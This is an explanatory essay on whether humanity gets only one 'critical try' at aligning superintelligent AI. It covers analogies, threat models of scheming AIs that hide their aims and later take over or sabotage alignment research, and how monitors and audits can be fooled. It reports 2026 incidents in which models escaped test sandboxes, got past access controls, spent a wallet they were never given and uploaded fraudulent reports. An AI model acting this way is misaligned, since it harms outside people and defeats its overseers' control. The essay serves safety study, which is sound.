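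The investigators considered about 60 possible failures and judged it most probable that oxidiser had seeped through valves during the long flight and met fuel in the titanium tubing. Tests supported this but did not prove it, and they could not rule out three other causes. NASA had lost the spacecraft and, because the transmitter was off, most of the evidence about what went wrong. The board recommended that future spacecraft be able to send data during critical events.

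Yudkowsky uses Mars Observer to show how much a new situation can surprise even careful people. Its engineers knew the relevant physics, had experience from earlier probes and could test parts on the ground, but no ground test reproduced eleven months in space. The investigators supported his point when they criticised the programme for relying too much on hardware, software and procedures from satellites with fundamentally different missions. Several steps in the pressurisation were also happening for the first time on that flight.

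The board also found that a single faulty part could disable the functions that controlled some of the spacecraft's backups, though it did not blame the accident on this weakness. AI monitoring could have a similar weakness. If a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another, a flaw in the model may affect both copies, so the monitor may fail when the company needs it.

Both losses were permanent only for the missions, unlike the failure the threshold argument is about. NASA could build other spacecraft because the people, laboratories and money were still on Earth.

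### Defences that take longer to build than an attack

In the fall of France, an enemy also limited the time available to correct mistakes. The French began building the Maginot Line eleven years before the German attack, but had only a few weeks to correct its weaknesses once the attack began. As more German battalions crossed the border, the French had more information but less time to use it.

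A reader of *Irretrievability* questioned whether people would have so little time to respond to AI. If an AI crisis took years to unfold, a worldwide ban on training the largest models might still work partway through. The fall of France cannot show how long people would have with AI.

According to Yudkowsky and one of his readers, war games had correctly suggested that German forces could get through the Ardennes, but the French high command disregarded the results. This makes the case a weaker example of a danger that nobody could discover beforehand.

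Readers also corrected the popular story of the Maginot Line. One, quoting the historian Bret Devereaux, explained that the line was meant to channel a German attack through the Low Countries, where the French army could meet it. On this view the fortifications worked as intended, and France fell because its army lost the battle that followed. The same reader argued that French planners had also misjudged the consequences of defeat. They expected France to lose money and perhaps colonies, but did not expect a long occupation of Paris. If so, they took a risk partly because they thought they could recover from failure. An AI developer could make the same mistake by wrongly assuming that it could recover from an accident.

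Some defences are designed to hold even after part of them is lost. In *Collections* (2021), an essay on fortification, Devereaux contrasts the rings of forts that protected cities before the First World War with the trench systems that armies developed during it. Defenders rarely retook a lost fort, and at Liège German troops reached the city before they had taken any of the forts. German trench doctrine eventually called for three lines. Soldiers held the first thinly and expected to give it up, made their main stand at the second, and kept reserves at the third for counterattacks. Attackers typically captured the forward positions but almost never broke through into open country.

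AI developers could similarly assume that a model will get past its first safeguard, and they could prepare to detect and reverse the failure. This only helps while they have somewhere to fall back to. France regained its independence in 1944 because it had allies beyond Germany's reach, but if people lost control everywhere, they would have no such allies.

### The co-worker as mock dictator

An AI, unlike a spacecraft, might behave well during testing because it knows that engineers are watching. The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book illustrates this with a co-worker named Bob, whom you are thinking of making the dictator of your country. You first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. In the town, the people he bullied could still beat him up and refuse him the real job. As the real dictator, he could order the army to intimidate parliament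 and oversee the next election. If Bob is selfish but sensible, he would behave well in the test and abuse his power once he had the real job, even though his character hadn't changed.

How much the trial tells you depends on how well an untrustworthy Bob can keep up the act. Suppose you start out thinking there is a 10% chance that he would abuse real power. If an untrustworthy Bob never slips during a trial, 100 trials without an incident leave your estimate at 10%. If he slips in one trial out of 100 on average, and the trials are independent, 100 clean trials lower your estimate to about 4%, and 500 lower it to less than 0.1%. Safe tests can therefore be very informative if a badly motivated AI makes occasional mistakes, but they reveal nothing about its motives if it makes none. (The next section examines whether weaker systems' failures teach enough.)

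Giving Bob a real army would show what he does with one, but the test would no longer be safe. You could instead make him believe he has an army. AI developers can try this because they control what a model sees during testing. They might also study its internal activity to predict what it would do with real power.

The supplement objects that such predictions depend on a theory of how the AI thinks, and that nobody can check this theory in the conditions that matter until the AI has a real opportunity to take over. The AI may also think differently by then, because it has become more capable or designed a successor. Developers therefore cannot make the final test both completely realistic and completely safe.

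In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo compared this with testing a rocket. Engineers can replace an astronaut with a dummy of the same weight because the rocket behaves the same way with either. He asked readers to imagine instead that the flight software had a setting that showed whether people were on board, that many other calculations depended on it, and that the engineers could not read the code. A hundred successful flights with dummies would then be much less reassuring.

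In Barak's version of the analogy, Bob starts as an intern and takes on more real responsibility over time. He might later run an actual town and then a province, so people would see how he used power before he could seize the country. This makes the tests more realistic while limiting the damage he can do. However, even a provincial governor who has always behaved well has never had a real chance to take over the country, so people would still be partly guessing how he would behave after the last promotion.

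Kokotajlo also separated the two properties in the phrase "first critical try". An attempt is a first try to the extent that it differs in important ways from all earlier ones, and it is critical if failure would be unacceptable. Developers can make an attempt less of a first try by testing more realistically, and less critical by adding safeguards, monitoring and rewards for AI systems that cooperate. If a single such attempt and ordinary overoptimism were the only problems, he would give people about a two-thirds chance of success. He put the chance of failure on the current path at 80 or 90%, because he expects several such attempts and because companies understand AI poorly, share little information and are racing one another. The race worried him more than the lack of understanding or openness.

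### When AI does the research meant to correct it

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has described a different way people might get only one chance. Developers will probably use each model to help design the next, and a misaligned model could undermine safety research so that its successor shared its aims instead of people's. Hubinger thinks a single new model is unlikely to become capable of taking over the world directly, but a misaligned model could leave that to a more capable successor. Meanwhile, people might build such models into much of the economy.

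This resembles Viking 1 more than the fall of France. People use safety research to find out that a model is misaligned and learn what to do about it. If the model does much of that research and secretly does it badly, people lose the ability to correct it while everything still seems to be working. The critical moment would then be when they began to rely on the model's findings, perhaps long before any AI could win a fight against them.

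Hubinger does not consider this inevitable. He thought the models available when he wrote were quite well aligned, and gave each of his scenarios less than a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe. He said his company still relied extensively on people to catch alignment problems.

The researcher Hubinger was answering had proposed using each aligned model to help align the next one, with people checking the work for as long as they could. That researcher expected dishonest research to show up in a model's written reasoning or when the previous model examined it. Another participant added that if developers cross-checked the results, a dishonest model would have to reason more carefully to avoid being caught, which would give monitors more to find. Hubinger doubted that a model would have to write down much of what it was doing. He also worried that people might detect misalignment but be unable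 to remove it, because training a model until it passes the detector may only teach it to fool the detector.

The disagreement is partly about how independent the checks would be. If people can verify a result without trusting the model that produced it, they can correct the model's mistakes. If every check relies on a similar model, one hidden flaw could affect the research, its review and the design of the next system.

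### Why slow progress doesn't guarantee another chance

Collier argued in her review that if AI progress is continuous, people will get more than one chance. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply by a MIRI researcher, denies that this follows. It compares superintelligence to an asteroid discovered so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. People would have learned many useful things from earlier space missions, but they would still have only one chance. According to the reply, the number of chances depends on whether failure is global, lethal and irreversible, not on how different the new problem is from earlier ones.

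The asteroid is a poor example here because people get only one chance to stop it simply for lack of time. The shield that nobody can test until the asteroid arrives is a better example.

Yudkowsky and Soares tried to keep an intelligence explosion out of their story about the AI Sable. The reply points out that Sable cannot improve itself much until it has taken control from people, and that the book also allows for thousands of AI systems instead of one. The reply agrees that slow progress would help, since researchers could study weaker systems for longer. But if a weaker AI tries to take over and fails, researchers gain experience with an easier problem and still have only one attempt at the hard one.

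Collier replied that she should not have said the argument required FOOM, but she still thought it required "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous system and the ones before it. In the book's story, Sable gains both the ability and the desire to escape in a single night. A defender of the book disputed this, noting that earlier versions of Sable think about how to avoid retraining. Collier also objected to defining superintelligence to include the power to take over. She expected a wide range of ability levels at which AI would outperform human experts but still be unable to take over alone. What happened in that range would depend on how people responded.

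Collier and the MIRI researcher now disagree less than their original exchange suggests. Collier said she would agree that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but she rejected the book's claim that everyone will certainly die. The MIRI researcher agreed that the book fails to show this is certain. So a failure can be irreversible without an intelligence explosion, but irreversibility alone is not enough to show that failure is certain. An intelligence explosion would make the case easier to argue because people would have less time to respond.

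### Single chances are often won

We can infer little about the chance of success from having only one attempt, as the German victory in 1940 shows. One reader of *Irretrievability* argued that winning a war requires only making fewer mistakes than the enemy, while landing on Mars requires getting nearly everything right. He thought the difficulty depends on both the task itself and how much real conditions differ from the tests, and that Yudkowsky's essay argued for the difference in conditions but didn't really discuss how hard the task is.

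Yudkowsky thinks that AI developers lack an approach to superintelligence that should work for well-understood reasons. He compares them to an aerospace engineer asked to design a contagious virus that reverses ageing. The engineer would refuse, because nobody has a good enough theory of what a working virus would look like. NASA's careful procedures help engineers carry out an idea that should already work, but they can't supply the idea. People can accept that there is only one chance and still dispute Yudkowsky's claim about how little developers know.

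Small satellites give a rough idea of how beginners do on a first try. A former aerospace engineer in the discussion reported that, until about 2009, around half of CubeSats, small satellites often built by students, never made contact or stopped transmitting within days. The failure rate later fell to about 20%. He attributed much of the improvement to serious companies launching many copies of the same design and to beginners buying parts that had already flown. A success rate of one half is much higher than a reader might expect from Yudkowsky's argument, but a CubeSat is about the easiest thing to build for space. The improvement also came largely from repetition, which isn't possible with a critical try.

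The weaker side can have a better chance in a single contest than in a series. Suppose people have a 30% chance of winning one contest against an AI. In a best-of-five series with the same odds in each contest, their chance of winning falls to about 16%, because luck matters less over several contests.

Another reader asked whether an AI attempting a takeover would also have only one chance. If so, its first attempt might well fail, and people could then shut it down. Some participants replied that an AI could be so much more capable than people that this would hardly matter, just as a strong chess player needs only one game to beat a baby. That may be true of a vastly superhuman AI, but the first AI to attempt a takeover might not be that capable. It would also have to predict how billions of people would react without being able to practise in the real world.

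The AI's single chance is not equivalent to people's, though. If people don't notice a failed attempt, or don't trace it to the AI, the AI can try something else. People have to stop every attempt, and even with a 90% chance of stopping each one, they would have only a 35% chance of stopping all ten of ten independent attempts. An AI could also ruin people without gaining anything itself, for instance by releasing a disease and then failing to keep its own computers running. On the other hand, people might learn so much from the first attempt they caught that the next one would be far harder. How many chances an AI gets therefore depends heavily on how well people detect failed attempts.

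### Drift against correction

One participant in the discussion of *Irretrievability* proposed replacing the argument over what counts as a single shot with control theory, the study of how to keep a changing system on course. A system cannot be recovered when it drifts off course faster than its controllers can bring it back. Viking 1's controllers instantly lost all ability to correct mistakes. On Mars Observer, if the most probable explanation is right, the problem grew for eleven months without any instrument detecting it. French commanders misjudged both rates, expecting the German army to advance more slowly and their own troops to arrive sooner.

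A simple model shows how a critical point can arise from two steady processes. Suppose AI systems make 20 harmful changes a week to a company's software, and human reviewers can find and repair 25. Some of the changes damage the reviewers' own tools, so for every ten unrepaired changes they can make one repair fewer each week. If B is the number of unrepaired changes, then

weekly change in B = 20 − (25 − B/10) = B/10 − 5

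The backlog shrinks if B is below 50 and grows if B is above 50. These numbers are invented, but they show how much can depend on a small difference at the start.

| Unrepaired changes at the start | Repairs per week at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 21 | The reviewers clear the backlog in about 16 weeks |
| 50 | 20 | The backlog stays the same |
| 60 | 19 | After about 30 weeks the reviewers can repair nothing |

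The last case develops gradually. The backlog grows by about one change in the first week, and the reviewers go on making repairs for months. At first, they could recover if the company gave them enough help to make two more repairs a week, which would raise the tipping point from 50 to 70. But the backlog passes 70 after about seven weeks, so the same help would work in week six but fail in week eight, even though the reviewers could still make about 18 repairs a week without it.

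This description gives gradualists and pessimists something to measure. A company can record how long it takes to detect a harmful change, decide what to do and reverse it, and check whether those times are growing. Speed also matters again, because slower drift or faster repair can keep the backlog below the tipping point indefinitely. Irreversibility becomes a matter of degree. Another reader compared the situation to a struggling start-up, whose founders can try again after each mistake, but with less money and a worse reputation.

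The participant who proposed the control-theory reading acknowledged that it is limited because an AI, unlike a spacecraft, might interfere with the repairs or hide its changes. If the AI made a backlog of 60 look like 40, the reviewers would expect to finish in 16 weeks and would have no reason to ask for help during the seven weeks when a little help would be enough.

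## Do the failures of weaker systems teach enough?

People learn a good deal from the failures of weaker AI systems, but nobody has shown that they learn enough to make the critical try safe. Gradualists expect to see failures at every stage and to learn from each one. Yudkowsky and others reply that the last lesson has to work in conditions that nobody could test beforehand. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more than twenty incidents in which their models took unauthorised actions. These incidents support the prediction that failures will be visible, but they are weaker evidence that the fixes will work on more capable models.

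### Learning something and learning enough

Christiano accepts that there is a critical try, but in his 2022 essay "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" he complained that Yudkowsky often conflates this with the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment beforehand. He expected plenty of feedback about what works, as in ordinary research and development, and readers quote this passage in the discussion of *Irretrievability*.

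In 2026, readers argued about whether this complaint was fair. One compared Yudkowsky to a painter who asks whether she will sell enough pictures to cover the rent, and said that telling her sales bring in money doesn't answer her question. Another went back to "AGI Ruin" and found its later points extremely negative about how much information from weaker systems would help with dangerous ones. That reader called Christiano's version a mild exaggeration.

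Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher whose 2022 comment was part of the argument, then restated his view in terms of probabilities. He wrote that at each level of capability there is some chance of a catastrophe that people cannot recover from. Work with less capable AIs can lower that chance, by an amount that depends on how long people have, how well they use the time and how closely the weaker AIs resemble the stronger ones. After a limited number of rounds, either a catastrophe has happened or people have handed the problem to AIs that can manage it from then on.

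Two people can agree about how much preparation helps and still disagree about whether it is enough. Suppose there are five dangerous levels and preparation halves the risk at each. If the risk per level would otherwise be 10%, the total risk falls from 41% to 23%. If it would otherwise be 50%, the total falls from 97% to 76%. Marks thinks Yudkowsky models the effect of preparation poorly, but neither of them puts a number on it.

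### What in-between systems could reveal

In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit traced many of the field's disagreements to whether people imagine AI capabilities jumping or rising continuously but very fast. Continuous progress, however fast, always produces systems of intermediate ability. Some would be slightly better than people in certain fields but still bad at planning how to kill everyone. Others would try to deceive people but do it badly.

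In Kulveit's example, developers test a large model throughout its training on tasks designed to reveal deception. If the model's skill grows continuously, it cannot go from very bad at deception to fatally good at it in a single training step. At some point the developers should have a model that tends to deceive but does it badly. They could try out alignment methods on it and show it to sceptics. They could also slow down or stop if its skill began to rise steeply.

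Kulveit warned that continuity does not solve alignment, and his readers doubted that developers would stop in time. One reader imagined a new algorithm that took an AI from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit replied that the developers would still be choosing to continue past the human level, and that they might have learned to watch for it from an earlier, smaller disaster. Another reader said that an AI might pretend to have stopped improving, as some animals pretend to be injured.

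Barak describes a series of models, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, each a little more capable than the last and doing more demanding work in the real world. In his account, researchers use what they learned from the first n problems to deal with problem n + 1, so they never have to go straight from stopping a chatbot giving out drug recipes to preventing a takeover. He understood the book's story about Sable to require an alignment method that works one day and fails completely after a 16-hour run on 200,000 chips, and he does not believe this will happen. He does expect the methods of 2025 to stop working eventually, and he thinks that if nobody replaces them, the harm from AI will grow exponentially, as its capabilities do.

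Some of AI's history supports him. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but Collier notes that people have had plenty of time to study systems in that range. She also cites "Sydney", a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage. By September 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and such open hostility was extremely rare. People had seen the failure in a weak system, and methods for preventing it worked at a much larger scale. But Sydney's hostility was easy to notice, and Collier doubts that the same methods will work on far more capable and independent systems.

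### The last step

In a comment under Barak's review, Yudkowsky replied that people can learn from their failures Before, but that After, "failure kills the observer". He wrote that moving continuously from one to the other "does not change the need to generalize across them".

A reader of *Continuity Assumptions* made a similar point about a single day's progress. Suppose yesterday's AI could not kill everyone and today's, which is only very slightly better, can. Yesterday's AI never had that option, so nobody has seen how it would have behaved with it. A tiny gain in capability can therefore make the earlier evidence significantly less useful.

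Another participant asked Barak whether he meant that people would learn how to prevent an AI from attempting takeover by studying different problems, such as users tricking models into breaking their rules. Barak answered that there is no single "Game Day", because models are already in use and their responsibilities keep growing. His answer is good for bad habits that show up whenever a model works, such as lying about mistakes, but weaker for behaviour that depends on the model having a real chance of winning.

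Even methods that generalise perfectly might not be enough. One commenter imagined a technique that always brings an AI's aims to within the same small distance of what people want. A weak AI with these nearly correct aims would be mostly helpful, but an AI that could take over might get rid of people to satisfy its slightly different aims more fully.

Another commenter raised a similar problem with rare failures, arguing that current methods make serious failures less frequent without limiting how serious they can be. If models fail badly once in a million tasks and carry out a billion tasks a year, there will be 1,000 bad failures a year. People can repair the damage if the worst of these is a deleted database, but not if it is a takeover.

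Barak asked what evidence from current AIs would make the pessimists less worried. One reply proposed that before developers build more capable models, existing ones should almost never fail at safety-related tasks within their abilities. For example, they should almost never delete whole codebases or lie in their written reasoning. This standard for "enough" is testable, but a model that was good at deceiving its testers would also meet it.

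### If AI can hide before it can win

Visible failures could stop long before the danger arrived. A commenter on Barak's review gave an example with two levels of capability. Above level X, a scheming AI can reliably hide its aims and wait. At a much higher level Y, AI systems could take over together. The example also assumes that scheming AIs are loosely allied, so each is willing to leave the takeover to a later model.

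Suppose that X is 35 and Y is 95 on an invented scale, and that ten successive models are at levels 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100.

| Models | What a scheming model does | What people can learn about scheming |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 30 | Tries to hide its aims and sometimes slips | How often scheming arises and which fixes seem to reduce it |
| 40 to 90 | Hides its aims and waits | Almost nothing from its behaviour, since an honest model would act the same way |
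| 100 | Can take over with its allies | Whether the fixes worked, when it is too late to change them |

A fix that developers tested on the first three models has to work on the tenth, seven generations after the last visible failure. If the fix stopped working at level 50, nobody would find out from the models at levels 60 to 90. The weaker schemers may also be a poor guide to the stronger ones, because an AI that cannot hide its scheming may differ in other important ways from one that can.

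The model at level 30 is the most similar to the dangerous ones, but it is the hardest of the first three to study. Suppose developers train 100 models at this level, 40 of them turn out to be schemers, and an audit catches 20 of those. The developers then change the training and repeat the experiment, and the audit catches only five. The change may have reduced the number of schemers to ten, with the audit still catching half, or there may still be 40 that learned from the change to hide so well that the audit catches only one in eight. Developers could investigate by deliberately training some models to scheme and counting how many the audit misses, though these models might hide differently from those that became schemers by accident.

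The example depends heavily on the alliance between models. Barak thinks it unlikely that a model would care only about taking over, identify with its successors and wait several generations for one of them to act. Without an alliance, a scheming model at level 60 gains nothing by waiting for a successor with different aims. It might act early and fail, or reveal itself in return for a deal. For this reason, the commenter suggested creating schemers without shared aims.

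The distance between X and Y matters as much as their order. Better monitoring raises X, so people can learn from visible failures for longer. Better defences raise Y, which postpones the danger, but without better monitoring they also lengthen the period in which people learn little. If Y were below X, AI systems could take over while they were still bad at hiding. People would probably see some clumsy attempts, but one of them might succeed.

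Barak accepted that scheming and collusion are among the hardest things to study, but he still expected useful results from current models, even if they were that the problem gets worse with scale and has no good solution yet. Researchers including Barak had already observed some tendency towards covert behaviour, which suggests that the models they tested were below X.

### Tempting an AI to act early

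Developers might also get a scheming AI to reveal itself by making it overestimate its chance of a successful takeover. Another commenter under Barak's review imagined an AI whose chance rises by one percentage point a day and which acts once it believes the chance is 23%. If developers can trick it into overestimating by five points, it will act on day 18, when its real chance is 18%. If they contain it, they can study the failed attempt.

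An 18% risk of takeover is far too high for an experiment, and a more patient AI would raise it. If the AI waits until it is 99% sure of success, the same trick provokes an attempt with a 94% chance of succeeding. To reduce the real chance to 1%, the developers would have to convince an almost powerless AI that it was sure to win, or very nearly so. The commenter also doubted that developers would know what the AI believed, and questioned what they could do with the captured AI beyond making the next one wait slightly longer.

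Barak objected that this treats AI as one entity with one aim. Many copies of a model would be running, and several companies would have their own models, so some would probably act too soon. If each of 1,000 copies independently had a one in a thousand chance of being caught, there would be a 63% chance of catching at least one. But copies of the same model tend to make the same judgements, so the real chance could be much lower.

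### The incidents of 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real computer systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. AISI reported a separate case on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access while the model attacked a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The models in all these tests ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses in its public releases.

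Finding the incidents took more than one search. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first three came from a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the models did. That scan missed a set of transcripts of models with internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

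*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had listed 19 incidents by mid-October. Most were from May and June, and OpenAI typically took months to find or report them. The table includes three of OpenAI's incidents and Anthropic's fourth.

| What the model did | When | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to a real outside system | January | Anthropic found it in August |
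| An internal OpenAI model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data | June | OpenAI disclosed it in October |
| A model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol family made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it | 26 June | OpenAI found it in September |
| An OpenAI model that grades other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings | 6 October | OpenAI had disclosed it by 16 October |

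Gradualists predicted failures of this kind. Several affected outsiders, but none came close to a catastrophe. The models also often left evidence of their reasons, and developers can learn a lot from it. The model that took the hospital data repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether its actions were ethical, and then continued. The model that spent the cryptocurrency decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

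The record does not show whether failures are growing in size or number, as Barak expects them to if alignment fails. Both companies searched much harder in the second half of 2026, so they would have found more incidents even if the models had not changed. A list of detected incidents also cannot show how many models hid their behaviour successfully. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that frontier models are getting harder to oversee.

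### Will the fixes hold?

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in order to complete a narrow task. Before it found the incidents, Anthropic had described both alignment problems in its system cards, which report how its models behaved in testing, but knowing about them had not been enough to remove them.

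Barak's series of models also depends on developers learning from failures in time to improve later models. AISI tested two later Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, between the January incident and its discovery in August. Suppose a company introduces a model every three months and takes seven months to discover a failure. It can apply what it learns from the first model to the fourth at the earliest. Faster detection would therefore help even if the company learned nothing more from each incident.

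According to Forlini, OpenAI responded with measures including stronger security, better grading of models' behaviour, and monitoring of all its evaluations and reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour). It also blocked live internet access during training and evaluation. This is sensible, but it prevents incidents whether or not the models have become better behaved, so fewer break-ins would not show what the next model would do with an internet connection. Developers would learn more by giving that model a convincing imitation of the internet and measuring how often it broke the rules.

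Training can also make the problem harder to see. The automated grader in the hospital case marked some of the model's responses incorrect and others correct. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, argued in September that when a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the model and makes similar cheating more likely. If a grader catches only clumsy cheats, training will discourage those and encourage subtler ones. The developers would see fewer failures and might conclude that their fix had worked.

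People may also fail to act on what they know. A reader of *Irretrievability* wrote that at least two people had worked out, in classified reports, how a reactor like Chernobyl's could explode under the conditions in which it did. Officials thought a technical fix was too expensive for such a risk, so they forbade operators to let the reactor get near those conditions. But the control room did not display the figure operators needed in order to comply. Barak fears a similar future, in which people have many chances and miss them all.

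When OpenAI published six of its reports on 16 September, it said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

### Deciding before the evidence is in

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, doubts that evidence will settle the argument in time. In his TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He did not claim this figure was precise. He chose it because several of the most fundamental debates about AI safety remain open, and he expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course. He called for a pause in AI development now.

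According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of the essay, Irving thinks an AI would need only four types of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other AIs. He considers these very close to the abilities that companies deliberately train for. If he is right, making models more useful may also bring them closer to both X and Y.

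In an interview with Tom Reed (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving explained why he distrusts generalisation. He expects a "phase shift" when models go from human level to superintelligence, and all the data so far come from before it. He recalled Sparrow, a model he had worked on at Google DeepMind around 2022. Researchers had trained it mainly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist answers. When they also trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racism when answering questions but readily wrote horribly racist poems.

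A gradualist could use the same story as evidence for learning from failure, since the researchers noticed the poems and could change the training data or the method. Irving answers that developers may not get to do this with superintelligence. If an experiment produces a weak model, they notice and try again, but a serious enough alignment failure may be irreversible. He and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, argued about this in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. Irving thinks generalisation may improve as models do, but that companies rely on it too much.

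Gradualists would probably question whether there will be a single phase shift. If different skills pass human level at different times, as Barak expects, researchers can study how to supervise models in fields where the models already outperform their supervisors. That would give them some data from the other side of Irving's divide, though not from a model that is superhuman at everything and able to take over. Marks's view also implies that people can reduce the risk without first settling the whole argument, because preparation at each level helps even if nobody knows exactly how much.

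Irving and the gradualists disagree more about when to slow down than about whether to do research. Irving thinks the companies' present plans could work, and his new nonprofit, Resolution, plans to combine theory with small experiments that imitate the problems of supervising a superhuman AI. Kulveit would have developers slow down or stop if tests showed deception rising steeply, but Irving would have them stop now because the tests might miss the rise. He told Reed that agreement among fewer than ten people, including company chiefs and national leaders, could be enough to slow AI down, but that none of the chief executives wanted to hear the case for slowing down unilaterally.

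## Do defences improve fast enough to keep the critical point away?

Defences can keep the critical point away if people use each new AI ability for defence almost as soon as it appears. In 2026 software companies repaired flaws at record rates, partly because AI helped find them, but replacing vulnerable systems still took months or years. Such delays matter more when AI is improving faster. A society that is keeping up could therefore fall behind if progress accelerates, even without a jump in what any one model can do.

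### Each generation helps with the next

Gradualists argue that a superintelligence would not face the world as it is today, because by the time anyone builds one, people will have the previous generation of AI, which should be only slightly weaker. In MacAskill's version of this reply, people use each AI they have aligned to help align the next, so the team working on alignment gets stronger as the problem gets harder.

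*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes him calling the period between roughly human ability and strong superintelligence crucial and complaining that Yudkowsky and Soares's book skips it. During that period, people could put vast amounts of AI labour into alignment research, and they would have a much better idea of what the first superintelligent systems will be like. He thinks AI might go from automating AI research to true superintelligence in months or years. Which of the two it is matters a great deal to the chain, because if a new generation arrives every three months and the research needed to align it takes six, developers must either delay the new system or release it before the research is done.

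Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, made a similar objection to MIRI's position statement. He asked what would change if AI systems about as good as people at software engineering, AI research and computer security existed for several years before wildly superhuman ones. It would be far more obvious that AI was a huge deal. Researchers could study misalignment in these systems and also have them do research. People could go on using them for jobs that they would not trust a superintelligence to do. He thought that people could probably control such systems even if some were misaligned. (Whether they would make trustworthy helpers is a matter for the next section.)

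Shlegeris still put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%. One participant in the discussion estimated that three years with near-human AI would make a takeover about a third as likely. A defender of MIRI's statement replied that people who count on such a period are too confident about what it will look like.

Yudkowsky answered Shlegeris with a story about raising a dragon in a city. Whatever the keepers learn from the baby dragon has to work on an adult that can burn the city down, whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade. Shlegeris agreed that nobody can remove all the risk, but he saw no reason in the story to expect the lessons to fail. He compared them to a machine that works in America, which usually works in Australia too.

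The story also leaves out what the rest of the city does while the dragon grows. If the citizens had ten years to prepare instead of one day, they could rebuild their houses in stone. The speed of growth therefore matters even if the keepers learn nothing more from the extra time.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that people cannot leave every problem to later AI systems, because some challenges arise early and some opportunities to deal with them close early. If a dangerous weapon becomes possible before the AI that could design a defence against it, people will have to manage with the tools they already have.

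### Would weaker AI transform the world first?

Christiano's "Takeoff speeds" supports the gradualist reply by predicting a slow takeoff, which he defines as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% in recent decades. In "Arguments about fast takeoff", Christiano thinks the disagreement is mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AI. He expects weaker systems to have already transformed the world by then, so that whoever builds an incredibly intelligent AI will gain only a modest advantage.

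In his commentary in Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky disputed both the prediction and the comfort that gradualists take from it. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. He argued that an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would change little, because most of the remaining delay is bureaucratic. He also doubted that governments would respond to dramatic events in the way that people worried about AI imagine. Covid came in fairly predictable waves, yet rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses.

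Gradual technical progress may also show up late in economic figures. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into an AI-driven part and the rest. The AI part can grow for a long time before it noticeably affects the total. Suppose it grows smoothly, quadrupling every year, while the rest grows by 3% a year. In the four years before the first year in which total output doubles, output grows by only 67%, less than the doubling that Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff requires. If the AI part instead triples every year, also smoothly, output more than doubles in the corresponding four years, which meets the definition.

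Economic output is a rough guide to how well people could resist an AI. A country might grow rich on AI-written software without guarding its biological laboratories any better, or greatly improve its security during years of ordinary growth. For the critical point, a more useful measure is the time between a capability appearing in the best AI systems and defenders using it.

### A formula for defender lag

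Suppose that capability at the frontier doubles every T months, and that the AI defenders have in use is as good as the best of L months ago. L is the defender lag. The frontier is then ahead of the defenders by a factor of

lead = 2^(L/T)

With a lag of six months and a doubling time of four months, the lead is a factor of 2.8. If the doubling time falls to two months, the lead grows to a factor of 8. Suppose an AI could overcome all resistance once its lead reached a factor of 5. In the earlier notation, the capability it needs is D(t) = 5 × C(t − L), and the critical point comes when C(t) reaches D(t).

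| Doubling time | Lead with a 3-month lag | Lead with a 6-month lag | Lead with a 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |

Acceleration alone can push the lead above 5. Suppose the lag stays at six months and the doubling time starts at four months, but each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The lead reaches 5 after about a year and a half, during the sixth doubling. Capability would not jump at that moment, and the defenders' own AI would be improving faster than ever.

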